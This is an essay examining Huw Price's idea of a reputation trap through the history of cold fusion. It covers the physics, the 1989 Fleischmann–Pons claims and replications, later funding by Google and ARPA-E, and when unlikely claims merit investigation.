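# Huw Price's reputation trap and the cold fusion horizon

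## Huw Price, cold fusion and the 2015 essay

A claim is in a reputation trap when taking it seriously damages a scientist's standing, so outsiders avoid it and nobody listens to the insiders who defend it. The philosopher Huw Price introduced the term in "The Cold Fusion Horizon", an essay published in the online magazine Aeon in December 2015. His example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can take place in hydrogen-loaded metals at or near room temperature. Most physicists rejected the claim within months of its announcement in 1989. Price argued that this rejection had since become a refusal to look at new evidence, which is dangerous when wrongly dismissing a claim would have serious consequences. He had the same worry about warnings of technological catastrophe, including those about AI.

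Price is a philosopher of science whose earlier books deal with the direction of time and the nature of truth. He directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney from 2002 to 2012, then moved to Cambridge. He was Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy there when the essay appeared. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Other academics thought several of the risks the founders had in mind were far-fetched.

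### Why fusion normally needs heat

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases a large amount of energy. Nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other more strongly as they approach. The strong nuclear force pulls them together, but only at very short range, so the difficulty is getting them close enough. In the Sun, heat of around ten million degrees Celsius (the figure in the IAEA's *What is Nuclear Fusion?*) makes nuclei collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion. Fusion researchers on Earth work with temperatures of 100 million degrees.

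Quantum mechanics gives two nuclei some chance of fusing even when they start well apart. In his 1994 essay *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, the Caltech physicist David Goodstein worked out the odds for deuterium, the isotope of hydrogen whose nucleus holds a neutron as well as a proton. At the distance between the two nuclei in a deuterium molecule, the chance is forty or fifty powers of ten too small to explain what cold fusion researchers report. But it depends so steeply on distance that bringing the nuclei ten times closer would make up the shortfall.

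One known way to bring deuterium nuclei closer together without heat is to replace an electron in a deuterium molecule with a muon, a particle about 200 times as heavy. The nuclei are then about 200 times closer together. *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, a June 1989 survey in Physics Today, put the resulting increase in the fusion rate at eighty orders of magnitude. So no law of nature forbids room-temperature fusion in itself, but nobody has explained how an ordinary metal could bring the nuclei close enough.

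A second difficulty concerns the products of fusion. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they form helium-4 with so much surplus energy that it nearly always breaks up at once. About half the time it emits a neutron and becomes helium-3, and the rest of the time it emits a proton and becomes tritium, the radioactive isotope of hydrogen. In roughly one fusion in a million, the helium-4 survives and releases its surplus energy as a powerful gamma ray. Anyone who claims to have fused deuterium should therefore be able to show neutrons and tritium in quantities that match the heat.

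### The Utah announcement

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced at a press conference at Utah that they had produced fusion on a table top. According to Goodstein, they feared that Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, would beat them to it, and their own administration urged them on. Some scientists doubted the claim, partly because the pair had announced it at a press conference. Two days later the Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted a former director of Argonne National Laboratory who found it suspicious that they had gone to the press before submitting to peer review.

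The apparatus was a palladium rod inside a coil of platinum wire, in a bath of heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. Palladium absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. An electric current through the bath drove deuterium into the metal, and Fleischmann and Pons reasoned that nuclei packed so tightly, and still free to move, might collide closely enough to fuse.

Fleischmann and Pons's main evidence was excess heat, meaning more measured heat than the energy put in and known chemistry could account for. *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium* (1989) reported more than 10 watts of excess heat per cubic centimetre of palladium, sustained for over 120 hours. In another run, part of the electrode melted, and the accident wrecked the cell and part of the fume cupboard around it. Fleischmann and Pons thought it "inconceivable" that anything but a nuclear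 process could release so much energy.

Fleischmann and Pons counted neutrons at about three times the background level and found some tritium. Both measurements implied tens of thousands of fusions per second, but the heat would have required at least a hundred billion. They acknowledged the mismatch in print and attributed most of the energy to a "hitherto unknown nuclear process". On the evening of the press conference, a nuclear physicist at Caltech told Goodstein that if the heat had come from fusion, the neutrons would have killed both men.

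Laboratories around the world immediately tried the experiment. By June, Physics Today had reported more failures than successes. Groups at IBM, Bell Labs, Oak Ridge, Lawrence Berkeley and Chalk River in Canada, among others, found no neutrons at the level Fleischmann and Pons had reported. Two groups at Texas A&M and one at Stanford did see extra heat, and only with heavy water. A team at Georgia Tech withdrew its report of neutrons after discovering that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed.

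The most damaging criticism came on 1 May, at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore. Nathan Lewis, a Caltech chemist, described a long series of cells that had produced neither excess heat nor radiation, and explained how an unstirred bath or a badly placed thermometer could make it look as if there were excess heat. He had also checked Fleischmann and Pons's calculations. They had compared heat output with energy input in three ways, and only one put the output well above break-even, where the two are equal. That method assumed a cell voltage that Lewis judged to be about six times too low. At a second meeting, in Los Angeles, Pons conceded errors in the neutron data but stood by the heat measurements.

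In November 1989 an expert panel of the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence that the reported heat would lead to a useful source of energy. It advised against special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for well-designed experiments, and it admitted that it could not call every claim proved or disproved. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price 2026) quotes the panel's report at length and also criticizes the failed replications. Strict replication requires a full protocol, and Fleischmann and Pons had left out or described only vaguely how they prepared the palladium, loaded it with deuterium, calibrated the cell and ran controls. Most of the 1989 experiments were therefore approximations to the original. Messinger, Metzler and Price disclose that some of them work in the field, but their point is sound. It weakens the negative results as a refutation without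 strengthening the original claim, because the gaps were in the original paper and the laboratories that saw heat were working from the same incomplete description.

Research continued on a small scale, notably in Japan and Italy. Positive results kept appearing, but no one found a procedure that worked every time. Researchers came to prefer the name low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR), which is broader than "cold fusion" because it also covers claims that don't involve deuterium, such as those about nickel and ordinary hydrogen.

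### The dinner bet

Price's essay appeared in Aeon shortly before Christmas 2015. He had titled it "My Dinner with Andrea", a play on Louis Malle's film *My Dinner with Andre*, and was unhappy with Aeon's replacement. On 25 December he posted roughly the first half on his blog as *My Dinner with Andrea* (2015), in his original wording and with the links that Aeon's editors had cut. A complete text is in Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, but he had lightly edited that version for a workshop in 2017. Its first three paragraphs, which open with the discoverers of the bacterium behind stomach ulcers, are not part of the 2015 essay.

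Price's 2015 essay begins with a joke a physicist friend made on Facebook in 2011, that the laws of physics were being broken in Italy. The friend was referring to two news items. OPERA, a research team based at the Gran Sasso laboratory, had reported detecting neutrinos travelling faster than light. Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, had claimed to have built a cold fusion reactor, the E-Cat, that produced heat in commercially useful amounts, which was more than even believers in cold fusion had claimed.

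Price and his friend disagreed about which story was less improbable. The friend favoured the neutrinos because respectable scientists had done the work, whereas Rossi was a lone engineer with what Price called a "somewhat chequered past". Price favoured Rossi because of the physics. Faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn a basic principle of relativity. Rossi's claim required only an unnoticed way to tap energy that everyone agrees is locked up in atomic nuclei, "trapped like water behind a dam", and Price knew of no conclusive argument that this was impossible. His friend accepted the physics but still gave more weight to reputation. They bet a dinner on it. The friend would pay if Rossi had something genuine, Price would pay if the neutrino result held up, and they would split the bill if both claims proved false, which they thought by far the most likely outcome.

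The comparison makes Rossi's claim look slightly more plausible than it is. The energy is there, but a reactor of this kind would also have to release it without the radiation that known nuclear reactions give off. Goodstein had argued that the surrounding metal could hardly alter the products of deuterium fusion, because the reaction finishes about a billion times faster than a crystal can respond. Price's "no watertight argument" is compatible with a very low probability, and he did call LENR highly unlikely.

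The neutrino claim failed first. Someone on the OPERA team had failed to tighten an optical lead correctly, and the faulty connection accounted for the result. So the respectable team had made the mistake, and Price could no longer lose his bet. But the team's standing had also won its claim a prompt and thorough examination, which revealed the fault.

Rossi, meanwhile, seemed to Price to be doing well. *My Dinner with Andrea* lists the grounds:

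- Swedish and Italian physicists had tested the E-Cat and published reports in 2013 and 2014, both claiming heat far beyond any chemical explanation.
- Experimenters in Russia and China said they had duplicated the effect.
- The US patent office had granted Rossi a patent that it had earlier refused.
- A one-megawatt plant was reportedly on trial in Florida, and Rossi had the support of Tom Darden, an American industrialist whom he would later take to court.

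Price described the testers as scientists whose credentials were not in doubt, but there were reasons to question their independence. The biologist Jerry Coyne's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a hostile reply posted on 23 December, drew on a 2014 article by the physicist and science writer Ethan Siegel. Siegel had pointed out that Rossi himself helped to load the fuel, start and stop the reactor, and remove the powder afterwards. Several of the testers had also worked on Rossi's devices before.

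### The question Price drew from it

A working fusion reactor in a couple of shipping containers would be enormous news, so Price asked why most of his readers had never heard of Rossi, or of Robert Godes, whose company Brillouin Energy was making similar claims. The obvious sociological explanation, he thought, was that respectable scientists and journalists do not discuss cold fusion except to recall its disgrace. He then considered two reasons that might justify their silence.

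One possible reason for dismissing cold fusion is that attempts to repeat the Utah experiment failed. But failure to replicate "couldn't possibly be more than provisional", Price wrote in a passage that Slashdot's *Cold Fusion and the Reputation Trap* reproduced from Aeon. If the case against cold fusion rests on failed experiments, competent experiments that succeed ought to interest everybody. The other possible reason is that theory rules cold fusion out. Price replied that there would then have been no need for such a fuss about replication, and that the physicists he had asked called LENR highly unlikely but did not call it impossible. He recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine" one day before Leo Szilard worked out the principle of the chain reaction.

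Coyne agreed that one or two failed replications prove little, but said there had been far more than that, and that together with the theoretical objections they were enough evidence against cold fusion. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks cold fusion is probably real, but Price made the narrower complaint that results from 1989 cannot by themselves justify leaving results from 2014 unread. He blamed the reputation trap for this neglect.

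Price argued that accepting or pursuing cold fusion if it is false (a false positive) wastes some time and money, while dismissing it if it is true (a false negative) could deprive the world of a cheap, clean source of energy for a generation. He thought scientists should have set up a prize for the first reliable replication of the Utah results instead of a reputation trap. He suspected that wrongly dismissing other neglected claims, including some in his own field of extreme risks, could also do much more harm than wrongly pursuing them.

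Price did not assert that cold fusion is real, and his argument does not require it to be. He did not claim that the evidence for Rossi was "conclusive, even collectively", and he allowed that fraud or a large, persistent measurement error might explain it. He accepted that surprising claims need a great deal of evidence. He also granted that reputation traps are useful in ordinary science because they help keep a field stable, and he was unsure whether anyone could remove the harmful ones without letting in many bad ideas.

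Price's expectations went further than his argument required. He thought LENR would probably enter the mainstream soon, despite the reputation trap. According to the December 2015 text, fraud and error "are becoming increasingly unlikely" as explanations of Rossi's results, but the text he reprinted in 2022 has the weaker "seemed to be becoming".

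## How a reputation trap works and how a field gets out of one

By Price's definition, a field is in a reputation trap only when outsiders stay away and insiders go unheard. Distrusted insiders could still prevail if a respected outsider felt free to repeat their experiments, and timid outsiders might still come round if they trusted the people reporting the results. When both conditions hold, the only scientists whom others would believe have a reason not to look. Price adds that the stigma spreads to people who have merely kept an open mind, including himself.

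### The loop

For cold fusion, the loop began with the failed experiments of 1989. They gave the subject a bad name, which kept outsiders away and made it hard for insiders to get their work read. In 2015 two senior Swedish physicists, Rickard Lundin and Hans Lidgren, proposed a mechanism for Rossi's results. They reported that the journal *Plasma Physics and Controlled Fusion* would not send their paper out for review and that the main preprint server for physics also refused it. An editor may have had good reasons to turn down a theory of Rossi's reactor, but a paper that nobody reviews has little chance of changing anyone's mind.

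The trap reinforces itself when people cite the lack of respected support as a reason for staying away. A 2016 *New Scientist* editorial, which Messinger and colleagues quote, did this when it remarked that "not many respectable scientists would touch cold fusion today". That was probably true, but it is weak evidence about cold fusion, because respectable scientists would avoid a subject that could ruin them whether or not it had merit.

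Goodstein described a further effect, inside the field. Cold fusion papers almost never appeared in refereed journals, so they missed the criticism that other papers get. The researchers felt besieged and took one another's results at face value, because open disagreement would have helped their critics. In those conditions, he wrote, "crackpots flourish". This complicates Price's case more than Price acknowledges. After some years in a trap, a field may deserve part of its bad reputation, even if the trap made the field worse, and an outsider who samples the literature may well find that it confirms his contempt.

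Price's main charge is that the reasoning behind the neglect is circular. He says scientists ignore new results because they know cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know this because attempts to repeat the Utah experiment failed in 1989. That reasoning isn't quite circular, because old failures are a legitimate reason to expect a new report to be mistaken. It becomes circular when people leave new reports unread because the question is settled, and then call the question settled because no good new reports have appeared.

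Price also worried that science might be caught in what he called a meta trap. In such a trap, anyone who asks whether the barrier around a subject is too high looks like a sympathiser, so the question itself becomes disreputable and nobody reviews the barrier. He thought he had met an example in 2017, when a science journalist proposed an updated version of his essay for an annual collection of Australian science writing and a physicist on the committee vetoed it. Price doesn't report the physicist's reasons, and the physicist may simply have had a low opinion of the essay.

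Anyone who invokes the meta trap can dismiss any criticism as a symptom of it. Price guarded against this by applying the diagnosis only to readers who dismissed him without studying the evidence. Messinger and colleagues are less careful. They welcome readers who think them disreputable as "living manifestations" of the history they tell, and call such reactions pathological. But someone could read the experimental papers and still think badly of the field, and that judgement should be answered on its merits.

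### Doubt without a trap

Some doubts about cold fusion have nothing to do with reputation. In *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)*, Jerry Coyne objected that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. This is slightly off for ordinary deuterium fusion, where gamma rays are rare and the missing neutrons are a bigger problem. But the objection does apply to the usual explanation for the missing neutrons. Goodstein worked out that, to fit the reports, nearly every fusion reaction inside a metal would have to leave the helium-4 nucleus intact. About one in a hundred thousand would produce tritium, and neutrons would be rarer than tritium by another factor of a hundred thousand. Intact helium-4 normally comes with a gamma ray, so a cell producing watts of heat this way should emit enormous numbers of them. Believers therefore need one unknown effect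 that changes the products of fusion and another that turns the gamma ray's energy into heat.

Fleischmann and Pons's gamma-ray evidence made matters worse. When the water around a cell absorbs neutrons from deuterium fusion, it emits gamma rays of about 2.2 million electronvolts. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, the spectrum the two men first submitted peaked at about 2.5 million. Someone pointed out the discrepancy to Fleischmann at a seminar, and the manuscript changed before publication. Even Messinger and colleagues call the spectrum a blunder and think poorly of the attempt to repair it. A physicist who knew this story had reason to distrust Fleischmann and Pons, regardless of what was fashionable.

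An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish doubt of this kind from the trap. Suppose a sceptic gives cold fusion a probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. A laboratory then reports excess heat, and the sceptic judges such a report five times as likely if cold fusion is real as if it isn't. The report multiplies the odds by five, which makes them 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Three such reports, if they are independent, multiply the original odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which makes them 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%.

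The result depends mostly on the three reports being independent. If the laboratories share a faulty method of measuring heat, their reports tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, where one error would produce all three reports, the second and third add no evidence and the probability stays at about 5%. A sceptic might also think that laboratories in this field publish their successes but not their failures, so that a positive report is only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The sceptic could then rationally move from 1% to only 1.2% after one report.

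The trapped sceptic doesn't read the report, so the estimate would stay at 1% however good the evidence was. A sceptic who does read it may hold the same opinion of cold fusion, and their opinions differ only when better evidence arrives. This makes the trap hard to diagnose from outside, since someone who dismisses a bad paper unread says much the same thing as someone who has read it.

Nobody can read everything, so people use reputation to help decide what to read. In *Wiser Together* (2025), the philosopher Dominik Jarczewski treats reputation as second-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust a source. A bad reputation is a good reason for caution if somebody keeps checking that the source still deserves it. Without that checking, the problem of shared error applies to the sceptics too. If a thousand physicists think cold fusion is nonsense because they all heard about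 the same meeting in Baltimore, their agreement adds little to the evidence from that meeting.

### The evidence of stigma

Goodstein is the best witness, because he did not believe in cold fusion and had friends on both sides. One was Francesco Scaramuzzi, who ran a small low-temperature physics group at Frascati, near Rome. The group did respected mainstream work, including a device for firing frozen deuterium pellets into hot fusion plasmas, but it had also been reporting signs of cold fusion since April 1989. In December 1993 Scaramuzzi addressed the physics faculty of the University of Rome. He had answers to the main criticisms that Nathan Lewis had made in 1989:

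- His group's cell averaged the temperature of the whole bath, so a local hot spot could not mislead the thermometer.
- In some careful experiments the cells had absorbed far too little energy during their dormant periods to account for the heat that came out later.
- Several groups, his own included, had run control cells with ordinary water and found no excess heat.

He also reported American and Japanese data suggesting why the effect appeared only intermittently. Excess heat never appeared when the palladium held fewer than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and almost always appeared above that level.

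Goodstein wrote that the senior professors "listened politely, but they did not hear". He inferred this from their questions and later comments, and thought they had mostly felt sorry that such a good scientist was still obsessed. He didn't blame them. He wanted accomplished rivals to try to prove Scaramuzzi wrong, but there was "nobody out there listening".

The seminar also shows how lenient the field was about its own results. Other groups had found excess heat with ordinary water. This should have been alarming, because it suggested that either the heat had nothing to do with deuterium or the measurements were wrong. Scaramuzzi said only that those results had not been "consolidated". The 0.85 threshold did not turn out to make the experiment reliable either. Nearly three decades later, the US energy agency ARPA-E found that the field still had no widely accepted experiment that worked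 on demand. The professors may have missed little, but they did not listen in a way that would have let them know that.

In an April 1989 issue of *Nature*, its editor, John Maddox, was sceptical of cold fusion on ordinary scientific grounds, because there were gaps in what Fleischmann and Pons had reported. The same issue carried Steven Jones's more modest claim to have detected neutrons. A year later Maddox published a farewell to cold fusion, and his associate editor David Lindley asked whether "unrestrained mockery" and "a little unqualified vituperation" might have killed it off sooner. Lindley held up Lord Kelvin and Ernest Rutherford as models of scientific confidence. Messinger and colleagues point out that both men were famously wrong, Kelvin in dismissing geologists' estimates of the Earth's age and Rutherford in dismissing atomic power.

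Messinger and colleagues suggest that the hard line stemmed from the heavy criticism Maddox received for publishing results in June 1988 that would have supported homeopathy. Fleischmann and Pons were also difficult to deal with, and Pons publicly accused the journal of sensationalism. None of this makes ridicule a scientific argument. Lindley's article is better evidence of stigma than anyone's later recollection, but how far it put other scientists off is harder to establish.

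Julian Schwinger, who had won a Nobel Prize for helping to create the quantum theory of light and matter, thought the palladium lattice might make fusion possible. In August 1989 he submitted "Cold Fusion: A Hypothesis" to *Physical Review Letters*. By his account, the referees ignored the experiments he proposed and complained that he had not proved his assumptions. He had expected difficulty but not "contempt", and he resigned from the American Physical Society, which publishes the journal. Journals often reject speculative theory, but if Schwinger's account, the only one given here, is fair, his Nobel Prize did not get the subject a hearing.

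Twenty years later, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Robert Duncan, vice chancellor for research at the University of Missouri and an expert in measuring energy, to inspect an Israeli laboratory that reported excess heat. He expected to find nothing, but after two days there he concluded that the heat was real, and he said so on television in April 2009. Duncan recalled that a prominent professor from an Ivy League university then telephoned him in a fury, refused to go through the data with him and called people like him charlatans. Duncan's career survived, and in 2012 he founded a cold fusion laboratory at Missouri with $5.5 million of philanthropic money. Escaping the trap was therefore possible, at least for a senior administrator whom a donor was willing to back.

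These are mostly testimonies, and apart from Goodstein the witnesses either believed in cold fusion or hoped to. The sociologist Bart Simon studied the field independently in his book *Undead Science* (2002). Mosher recounts in a review, also titled *Undead Science*, that Simon spent time in a fusion laboratory and drew on exchanges with many scientists, some of them anonymous. Simon traced how quickly the mainstream branded the field as pseudoscience. Britz, in a less friendly review with the same title, complains that Simon is weak on physics and chemistry, but summarizes his main finding that cold fusion died for mainstream science and lived on in a parallel community. Some of its members were retired and worked at home, some were amateurs, and some diverted money from other grants. This last group fits Price's account, because researchers who hide their work cannot add to a field's visible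 support. A dissertation, *Demarcating Science*, goes further and argues that critics pushed the field out and worked to keep it out, but it is hardly neutral, since it takes cold fusion to be proven.

Some of the silence may also be the fault of cold fusion researchers who didn't publish their results, rather than of outsiders who ignored them. Michael McKubre, who led cold fusion research at the Californian laboratory SRI International for many years, made this complaint in 2017. "The barbarians are not outside the gates", he wrote, arguing that far too many of his colleagues kept their results secret in the hope of fame or money. He admitted he had done so himself.

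### Borrowed standing

A field in a reputation trap cannot escape by argument, because it cannot get a hearing. Someone whose reputation is strong enough to withstand association with the field can help it escape. This worked on a small scale in 1989, when Norman Ramsey, co-chair of the Energy Department's panel, threatened to resign unless the panel softened its report with a preamble he had drafted. Ramsey had just won the Nobel Prize in physics. The admission that not every claim could be called proved or disproved comes from that preamble. His co-chair, John Huizenga, later explained that losing a new laureate at the last moment would have damaged the report.

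Google did something similar on a larger scale. From about 2015 it spent about $10 million on around a dozen projects involving about 30 researchers, and kept the programme confidential until *Nature* published an account in 2019. The researchers found no sign of the effect that Fleischmann and Pons reported, but Google's name was still useful to others. In 2020 the European Union's research programme awarded about €4 million to a project called HERMES, coordinated from Finland. The project's official description cites Google's experiments while acknowledging that they found no evidence of cold fusion. A second project, CleanHME, coordinated from Poland, received about €5.7 million. Its description cites climate change and does not mention Google.

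US Navy researchers were more explicit. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a naval weapons laboratory in Maryland, was assembling a group of government laboratories to test the claims, and he told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2021 that "we got our impetus from the Google paper". He said others who had tried such work had considered it "a career ender". Gotzmer had been following the subject since 2003, when he talked with Fleischmann for four hours at a conference, and Google's involvement seems to have made it easier for him to act on his interest. Google's paper made the question respectable, as Price's account would predict. It can't have moved him by making cold fusion look more probable, because it reported a failure.

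Some researchers have tried changing the name instead. Japan's trade ministry was already funding "New Hydrogen Energy" in 1993, and CleanHME studies "hydrogen–metal energy". When a NASA team reported fusion inside a metal in 2020, one of its physicists, Lawrence Forsley, insisted that it was not cold fusion, although he had long belonged to the cold fusion community. Price thinks this was hair-splitting to avoid the stigma. I think that is a little unfair, since the NASA team set off its reactions with energetic photons, which Fleischmann and Pons did not use.

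The US Department of Energy slowly became more open to cold fusion research. In 2004 a second panel agreed almost unanimously that agencies should consider well-designed proposals, but researchers in the field complained that money was as hard to get as before. ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, held a workshop in October 2021 and described a "stalemate" in which nobody could get adequate funding without decisive evidence, or produce that evidence without adequate funding. This loop is much like Price's, but it depends on funding rather than reputation, so it could hold back even a reputable field if its effects were hard to reproduce. ARPA-E's director, Evelyn Wang, came closer to Price's diagnosis when she said that others had "shied away from this space".

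ARPA-E then committed about $10 million to eight projects at universities, small companies and a national laboratory. Messinger and two colleagues call this the most substantial American government investment in the field since the early 1990s. They write that Google's example "apparently" led to the workshop. Two of the three belong to a team in the programme.

The funding terms addressed the weaknesses Goodstein had described. ARPA-E asked for tests of specific hypotheses and insisted on publication in leading peer-reviewed journals. It also prioritized detecting neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles over measuring heat, because nuclear physicists would accept radiation as a sign of a nuclear reaction but had never accepted heat. Specialist teams at the University of Michigan and Texas Tech were to measure radiation and analyze materials. However, Goodstein had asked for a rival intent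 on proving the field wrong, and Duncan, whose laboratory is the one at Texas Tech, hardly fits that description.

### Price's remedies

When Price proposed a replication prize in 2015, Coyne replied that one already existed, because whoever confirmed cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. He called this an "anti-reputation trap". But a Nobel Prize goes only to someone who turns out to be right, while everyone who investigates cold fusion loses standing. A scientist who thinks the chance of success is one in a hundred may not find even a very large reward worth the risk. Price's prize would have the same defect. Its advantage would be the sponsor's name, because a respected body that offered the prize would also be showing that it considers the research respectable.

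By 2022 Price had four further suggestions. Scientists should have a rule, as memorable and familiar as "correlation is not causation", that tolerance for error depends on what is at stake. They should learn how reputation traps work, so that they can question their own reactions. They should stop using words such as "crank", "crackpot" and "debunk", because these words express disdain as well as disagreement, and people who don't understand the science can easily repeat them. And they should show more humility towards researchers who are closer to the evidence.

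The advice about insults is the most practical, since universities already have rules against bullying and many philosophy departments have guidelines for civil discussion after talks. Price considers the objection that good science would be harder to separate from bad without insults, and replies that police work would also be easier if officers could use violence freely. The advice about humility is riskier, since the people closest to a disputed experiment often work on it because they believe in it. In 2015, deferring to them would have meant trusting the men who tested Rossi's reactor.

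Price concedes, however, that reputation traps are often useful. He took the point from Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes "normal science". Most of the time, scientists solve problems within a shared framework, or paradigm, without questioning its foundations whenever a result conflicts with it. Most such anomalies are mistakes, and a profession that chased all of them would get little else done. Price accepts that a reputation trap protects this work by discouraging attacks on the paradigm, and that far more fringe ideas have failed than have been vindicated. Those that were right were usually accepted eventually. Barbara McClintock's discovery that genes can move within the genome was neglected for years before it won her a Nobel Prize.

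Price's complaint therefore applies only where such a delay would be very harmful. Yet he also says that his four suggestions of 2022 would do good throughout science, presumably including the areas where reputation traps are useful. The two positions are compatible if scientists can protect normal science by giving unlikely ideas a low priority without also making them shameful. *Nature* could have kept rejecting cold fusion papers in 1990 without asking in print whether it should have ridiculed their authors.

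## When an unlikely claim deserves investigation

Anyone who gives unlikely ideas a low priority still has to decide which of them to study at all. Price decides by what is at stake. His argument for studying cold fusion has three premises:

- Wrongly dismissing cold fusion (a false negative) would be very costly.
- Wrongly pursuing it (a false positive) would be cheap.
- The probability that it is real exceeds a low attention threshold, the level above which a claim deserves investigation even if few people would believe it yet.

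If all three are true, scientists should investigate, whether or not they expect to find anything. Price compares them to a ship's captain in cold waters. Even a captain with no compelling reason to expect icebergs needs a good reason to be confident that there are none before ordering full speed. Missing something good can be as bad as hitting something dangerous, since hungry sailors may die if they pass an island without noticing it. Price calls this rule "big bang, low bar" and also applies it to AI.

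One of Price's inspirations was the philosopher Heather Douglas, who writes about inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim. In a 2007 paper that Price quotes, she points out that two decisions can have the same error rates and still call for different standards. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack cases to avoid missing a real one, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas concludes that scientists should meet the same standards as everyone else in considering the consequences of their errors.

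The emergency room is an easier case than cold fusion because doctors know roughly what share of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, and they have quick tests that usually detect one. Nobody knows how likely cold fusion is to be real or has a test that would reliably detect it.

In 2019 Price set the threshold for attention at a 5% probability, which he considered generous to his critics. He asked who would ignore a 1 in 20 chance of interesting new physics, let alone carbon-free energy. By his account, the critics accepted the principle but thought the probability of cold fusion was far below 5%.

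### Working out the threshold

Such a threshold might come from comparing a study's expected benefit with its cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, s the chance that a study would show it if it is true, B the benefit of finding out, and C the cost of the study. The study is worth paying for if p × s × B is greater than C.

Suppose, for illustration, that a study costs $10 million, the benefit would be $100 billion, and s is 0.1. The study then breaks even if the claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true (p = 0.1%). Price's 5% is fifty times that threshold.

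The threshold rises quickly if the study is poor. The break-even probability is 1% if s is 0.01, and 5% if s is 0.002. Competing projects also raise the threshold. Suppose the same $10 million could fund research on an idea with a 20% chance of being right, a 50% chance of showing this if so, and a benefit of $5 billion. The expected benefit is $500 million, and cold fusion would need a probability of 5% to match it.

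The benefit also depends on whether a real effect would yield useful power. If the chance that cold fusion is real is 5%, and the chance that a real effect would yield useful power is 1 in 20, the chance of the $100 billion is only 0.25%. The size of the benefit depends on what other clean energy is available. Two of the Google engineers behind the company's cold fusion programme had concluded in 2014 that known renewable sources would not be enough, and the benefit is smaller if they were too pessimistic. Price's physicist friend added that cold fusion, if it worked, might create extreme risks.

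### The floodgates

The calculation shows why Price was unsure how to remove harmful reputation traps without "opening the floodgates" to bad ideas. If someone promises a benefit of $100 trillion, the break-even probability falls to one in a million, and few people can be confident that a strange idea is less likely than that, so anyone could get a hearing by promising a large enough benefit. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

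A fixed threshold of 5% would keep out most such ideas, but it conflicts with "big bang, low bar", which implies that the required probability falls as the stakes rise. If cold fusion has a 5% chance of being real, the physics alone might justify some research, and the argument from stakes is hardly necessary. That argument matters most when the probability is well below 5%, where people are also worst at estimating it.

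The rule can also require many failed studies before it justifies stopping. With s at 0.1, each failure lowers the probability only slightly. Starting from 1%, it would take 22 independent failures, costing $220 million, to bring the probability below the 0.1% at which such studies stop being worthwhile. Norman Ramsey raised this difficulty in 1989 in his preamble to the Energy Department's report, writing that believers could discount any good experiment that found nothing by saying it had failed for unknown reasons.

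One practical remedy is to pay for research in stages. At its 2021 workshop, ARPA-E envisaged first funding a search for at least one repeatable experiment, then funding broader research only if that search succeeded. Staged funding can limit a sponsor's losses without requiring prior agreement on the value of p.

Price's second premise, that a false positive does little harm, is mostly right about public money. Google's $10 million is tiny beside the $25 billion that its researchers gave as the international investment in ITER, the hot fusion reactor under construction in France. But a young scientist who spends five years on an effect that does not exist has lost those years, even if nobody ridicules the work. Price replies that much of the risk to careers comes from the reputation trap, so scientists could reduce that risk by removing the trap.

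Investigating an unlikely claim can also damage credibility. Messinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the Energy Department had built whole programmes around cold fusion and found nothing, it would have been a very public failure. *Nature* had reason to be nervous, since in the 1970s it had published a paper on extrasensory perception and a sympathetic article about the Loch Ness Monster. But the risk comes mainly from endorsing a false claim, which a small study need not do. Google avoided most of it by working in confidence.

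### Two government reviews

The US Department of Energy has reviewed cold fusion twice. Messinger and colleagues complain that neither panel considered what the world would lose if cold fusion were real and the panel dismissed it. The Secretary of Energy requested the 1989 review because of the "potential benefits from practical fusion energy", but that panel's report does not discuss the possible loss.

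Messinger and colleagues also think the 1989 panel, which found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would be useful, should instead have asked whether there was convincing evidence that nothing of interest was there. They use Douglas's courtroom analogy, in which failing to prove a defendant innocent is very different from proving the defendant guilty.

That objection would be strong if the panel had called for an end to the research, but the panel favoured modest support, which is roughly what the argument from stakes requires. It also suggested how to do the experiments, with sealed cells, more than one method of measuring heat, and exchanges of materials between laboratories. And if fields kept their claim to funding until someone had convincing evidence against them, hardly any would ever lose that claim.

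Researchers in the field asked for the second review, in 2004. Eighteen reviewers read a survey paper by Peter Hagelstein, Michael McKubre and other supporters of cold fusion, and nine of them also attended a one-day meeting. McKubre, who was not neutral, later said that those nine were almost uniformly positive. A third of the eighteen were at least "somewhat convinced" that there was experimental evidence of low-energy nuclear reactions.

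Price uses these figures against critics who put the probability of cold fusion below 5%. One reviewer in eighteen, or more than 5%, found the evidence completely convincing. But the share of reviewers who accept a claim is not the probability that it is true. If all eighteen had put the probability at 4%, none would have been convinced, yet a 4% chance might be well worth investigating. If seventeen had put it at 0.1% and one at 99%, the average would be 5.6%, almost entirely because of one reviewer.

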